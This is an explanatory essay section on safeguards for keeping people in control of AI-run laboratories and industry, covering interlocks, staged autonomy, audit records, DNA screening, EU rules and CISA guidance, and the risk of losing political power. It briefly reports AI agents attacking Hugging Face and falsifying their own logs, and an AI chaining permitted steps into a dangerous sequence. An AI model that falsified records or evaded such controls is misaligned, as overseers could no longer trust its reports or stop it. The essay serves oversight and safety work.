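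People could lose political power while remaining comfortable if rulers relied on machines for income and soldiers, and courts and elections stopped restraining those rulers. This could happen without wages falling or any AI system disobeying. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power through their wealth. Losing political power may matter most, because people who still have it can prevent mass poverty.

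Extinction requires much stronger assumptions. The machines would have to be self-sufficient, and the damage would have to reach everyone, including farmers in remote valleys and the machines' richest owners. As long as the owners control the machines, they have a strong reason to keep at least part of the planet habitable. For extinction to happen, the owners would have to lose control, fail to understand the danger, or belong to the minority that Critch expects to accept human extinction.

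Orangutans and blue whales survived enormous losses, and people live in far more places than orangutans do. But a large population does not guarantee that a species will survive. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and hunters helped drive them to extinction by 1914.

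## What could keep people in control?

Human control depends on being able to see what a process is doing, understand it, correct it and stop it. Each safeguard protects only some of these abilities, so an autonomous process needs several safeguards at once. For example, an emergency stop doesn't help people who don't know that anything is wrong, and even a perfect record is no use if nobody can stop the machine. Engineers were using most of these safeguards long before AI.

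### One reaction, five safeguards

*Safe-SDL* describes an AI planner that orders a pump to add all of a catalyst to a reactor at once, so that the reaction finishes quickly. A simulation predicts that the temperature would quickly reach 300°C, more than the cooling system can handle. The laboratory's safety software rejects the command and asks for a slower plan, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. If the simulation had underestimated the heat, the original command could have gone through. The paper names no laboratory or date, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

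An interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands, could still prevent an accident. One example is the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. Here, a temperature switch could cut the pump's power at 130°C, even when nobody is watching. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) notes that ordinary laboratory automation already uses interlocks and enclosures to protect staff. King argues that even the most capable planner should be physically unable to override an interlock. He also warns that an AI system can combine steps that are each permitted into a dangerous sequence. For example, a laboratory might allow its AI to heat a flask, close a vent and start a pump, but all three together could burst the flask. The interlock should therefore respond to temperature or pressure, not to particular commands.

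The engineers also have to decide what the switch should turn off. If it cut the power to everything, the stirrer and the cooling would stop too, and the catalyst already in the reactor would keep heating the mixture. In the safe state, the pump is off and the stirrer and cooling are on. As a backup, a pressure vessel can have a rupture disk, a thin piece of metal that bursts before the vessel does and needs no power or software.

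At A-Lab in Berkeley, work halts when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student gets an alert and can log in from bed to check the cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). This is sensible if the samples can safely be left, but a reaction that is producing heat may become dangerous before the student wakes up.

Limits on speed and materials give people more time to correct a mistake. If the dose of catalyst is 30 millilitres and the pump can deliver only one millilitre a minute, it cannot carry out the planner's original order. If the interlock trips after five minutes, the reactor contains only a sixth of the dose. Such limits matter most in very fast processes. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash heating, which takes a material above 3,000 kelvin (about 2,700°C) within milliseconds. No supervisor could react that quickly, so the equipment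 itself has to limit how much energy it can release.

Software can also tighten a limit as danger gets closer. *Safe-SDL* proposes doing this with control barrier functions. In a simple version, h is the gap between the highest permitted temperature and the current one, and the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The gap between the mixture's temperature and the highest permitted temperature may shrink each minute by no more than a fixed fraction, γ, of its current size. If the highest permitted temperature is 120°C and γ is 0.1 per minute, a mixture at 70°C may warm by at most 5°C a minute. At 110°C it may warm by at most 1°C a minute, and at 120°C not at all. When a command would break this rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that complies. But this works only if the controller can slow the heating. Slowing the pump has no effect on catalyst already in the reactor, so the laboratory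 still needs a limit on the dose.

A person should approve the plan before the catalyst is added, because nobody can take it out again. Osprey, one of the systems *Safe-SDL* reviews, requires a person to approve a complete plan before any hardware moves. The plan gives the order of the steps, the resources they need and an assessment of their safety. Approval at this stage helps people understand the plan and correct it while it is still easy to change, but only if the person approving it can tell a good plan from a bad one.

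The laboratory can also increase the AI's autonomy in stages. At first, a person approves every addition of catalyst. Later, the AI runs the reaction while someone watches, and eventually the AI works within fixed limits with someone on call. *Safe-SDL* suggests moving up a stage only after a period, typically hundreds of operations, without an incident, and moving back down automatically if one occurs.

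After 300 safe runs in a row, a laboratory can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of runs go wrong. If it does 20 reactions a day, it could still have an accident every five days. That might be acceptable if the accident is spilled dye, but not if it is a toxic gas leak. The safety record also applies only to the AI model used in those runs, so a laboratory that switches to a new model should go back to an earlier stage.

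### Finding out what actually happened

No interlock will trip if an experiment goes wrong without getting hot or building up pressure. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected ring-shaped by-product along with the intended chemical. Both had the same mass, so the instrument that weighs molecules couldn't tell them apart. The AI system treated the reaction as a success, continued with the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second instrument that detects how a molecule's atoms are arranged.

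This kind of check protects people's ability to see and understand what is happening. It works best when the two instruments fail in different ways, since two copies of the same instrument would have made the same mistake.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that simulates each plan before any equipment moves. VERID rejects plans that overfill a container, risk a collision, stir too fast or mix incompatible chemicals. A check like this would probably have caught the overfilled wells in GPT-5's Boston experiments, but not the unit error that left wells with only two sugars, because that mixture was harmless and fitted in the wells.

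VERID also reconstructs each run for people to review. It lines up the code with video of the robot and a history of every well, so a scientist can go straight to the step that failed. Because this review happens after the run, it can only help people correct later runs.

Any such record has to be accurate. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in their own logs. *Safe-SDL* proposes signing the records cryptographically and storing them where nobody can change them. This prevents later tampering, but an AI that writes the entries can still sign false ones. Records that come directly from the instruments are harder to fake.

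### Who may use the laboratory, and what may it make?

These safeguards assume that the laboratory's users mean well. In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) also consider malicious users. They propose training and licensing the people who use scientific AI agents, and auditing logs of their requests. They would also train the agents to recognise risks, supervise which tools they use, and give them accurate feedback about the effects of their actions. This is a position paper and doesn't test whether the measures work.

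One danger it describes is that a user could split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. An agent that judges each request separately may miss the harm. An auditor who reviews all of the user's requests together is more likely to detect it, unless the user has spread them across several laboratories.

Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen their orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. If something matches, a person reviews the order before the company makes anything. Screening is a form of approval before an irreversible step, and it is especially valuable for living products that nobody could recall.

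Screening DNA orders has obvious gaps. A customer can divide a sequence among several suppliers, and a newly designed one may not resemble any on the screening list. A laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA does in Shanghai, doesn't have to order from a supplier. To cover such a laboratory, the screening would have to be part of the machine that makes the DNA, and the AI that runs the laboratory shouldn't be able to switch it off.

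### What the rules require

Laboratories and factories adopt many of these safeguards voluntarily. The European Union is making some of them compulsory through the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

The new dates in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The table also includes *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate.

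| Rule | Status | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into many regulated products | People can monitor, interpret, override and stop the system |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027, with requirements for high-risk AI due by 2 August 2028 | Machines are safe before anyone sells or uses them |
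| CISA's guidance | Voluntary, published 3 December 2025 | A person takes part when AI actively controls equipment, and the plant can run without AI |

Article 14 comes closest to protecting all four abilities. It also requires that supervisors can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this duty is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and doesn't deal adequately with causes of over-reliance such as the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

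The stand-alone systems include AI that performs a safety function in the supply of electricity, gas or water. But most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, don't apply directly to AI in factory machines, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Parliament says the change will remove overlapping rules and keep an equivalent level of protection. industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions, calls it one of the most alarming parts of the agreement. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

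Until then, the Machinery Regulation has its own rules for machines that learn. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, adds that manufacturers have to consider how such a machine will behave after they sell it. The machine must also store data each time its safety software makes a decision.

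Many of these rules may not apply to research laboratories. The AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research on AI systems before they go on the market, although Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that the Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. An unusual robot running a new kind of AI could therefore fall outside both laws, though it may need supervision more than a standard factory robot does.

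The definition of a safety component is another difficulty. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that only improves performance, automates work or controls quality isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The planner with the catalyst had only the goal of finishing a reaction quickly, so it would count only if a bad dose could hurt someone. The manufacturer would have to work that out beforehand.

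CISA's guidance is voluntary, but it is the most practical of the three. It advises plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network, so that the AI can analyse the plant but not operate it. Where AI does control equipment, the guidance says operators should set a level of performance below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. It recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, which also helps them keep skills they would otherwise lose. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

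### Protecting industries that serve people

None of these rules would do much about the production web, because interlocks and stop buttons give control to whoever runs a machine, and the people who suffer in Critch's stories depend on machines they don't run.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch proposes that governments require human involvement in industry, for example so that someone is accountable for what a company does. He also wants to strengthen industries that serve people, such as health care and entertainment. A company that makes its money from patients has a reason to want them alive and can lobby for laws that keep them alive. Critch compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it, except that here the special interest group would be humanity.

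Critch chose to work on health care himself, partly because he thinks it is unlikely to cause conflict between countries. He argues that a large American lead in hospital quality would alarm China less than a large lead in education or entertainment, which can double as propaganda. He co-founded a health care company, so he has a financial interest in this argument.

The obvious weakness of Critch's plan is that these industries need customers who can pay. If people lost their wages, they would spend less on health care, and hospitals would have less money for lobbying. Hospitals could also automate their own work, and would then still serve people but no longer need them as staff. Governments and shareholders could keep paying for health care, but governments would do so only while they still answered to voters. The plan can therefore help people keep political power, but it would be a poor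 substitute for that power.

### When approval becomes a click

A law that requires human involvement could create jobs without giving anyone control. AutoDNA's longest experiment took 9,365 commands. A person who spent ten seconds approving each one would need 26 hours, and would probably stop reading the commands long before the end.

The best answer is to ask people for approval much less often. They could approve only the steps that nobody can undo, such as adding a catalyst, and let the AI move plates on its own. CISA similarly recommends that when AI changes how a plant operates, a person step in at predefined points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading.

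Companies can also test whether human approval works. Airport security scanners sometimes show staff an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag, to check that they are paying attention. A laboratory could similarly place a dangerous plan among the real ones and block it from running. If supervisors approved four out of ten such plans, the laboratory would know that their approval was a weak safeguard. The test can't show how supervisors would respond to a danger that nobody had thought to plant, but it is a much better check than counting how many plans they signed.

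### Keeping a shutdown affordable

Even an attentive supervisor may not stop a process that people can't do without. In the earlier example, a hospital relied on a single AI-run instrument to test its drugs, so nobody would press the stop button, even though it worked. The hospital could prevent this by having a second laboratory, run by people, test a tenth of the batches. The staff there would stay in practice and could test the most urgent drugs straight away if the hospital switched the AI off.

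A backup is only dependable if people test it. Hospitals regularly run their emergency generators to make sure they start, and a company could similarly run without AI for a day every few months. The rehearsals would show how much a shutdown would disrupt the company. If the disruption grew each time, the company would know it was becoming more dependent on AI while it could still do something about it.

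Backups cost money, so a company that gets rid of them can undercut one that keeps them. Backups will therefore probably last only if regulators require every company to keep them. The EU's rules require that many AI systems have a way to be stopped, but they don't limit how much people may come to depend on a system they might need to stop.

### Would production move elsewhere?

If one country requires backups and human approval, companies may build their factories in another. Governments that fear this can weaken their rules before any factory has moved. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* reports that the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's stricter section after sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, during a wider drive to make Europe more competitive.

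But some rules are hard for companies to escape by moving abroad. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to machines sold or used in the EU, wherever they were made. A company that moved its robot factory out of the EU would still have to meet the regulation's requirements for every robot it sold in the EU.

A country can sometimes regulate how a foreign factory operates, as well as its products, if the owner wants to sell there. US officials inspect foreign plants that make medicines for American patients, and they could similarly check that automated factories have manual controls and trained staff. Such inspections would have little effect on a country automating to build weapons for itself, so rivalry between states would remain a problem.

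### Slowing down automated AI research

All these safeguards take time to put in place. A laboratory needs months to build a safety record, and a parliament may need years to pass a law. Some proposals would gain time by limiting how much AI can speed up its own development.

Critch wants governments to allow a broad range of uses for AI but ban fully automated AI research and development. He thinks this is the main thing that could reduce the risk of losing control of the first AGI systems. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a similar limit, under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still unclear what would count as meaningful approval. For example, an engineer could formally approve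 thousands of lines of AI-written code without reading them.

Clymer and colleagues propose four minimum safeguards for companies whose AI does much of this research. One is for developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks the research creates. Reporting would burden companies far less than a ban, so it is less likely to drive research abroad. It would also help governments see what was happening, but they would still need the power to act.

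A ban on research by AI would be harder to enforce than a rule about factories, because outsiders can't easily tell whether people or AI are doing a company's research. Limits on physical expansion, such as a yearly cap on new electricity generation, would be easier to enforce because a new power station is difficult to hide. In Binder's model, such a cap would slow growth considerably. It would also raise the price of electricity for hospitals and homes, so a government would have to reserve some power for them.
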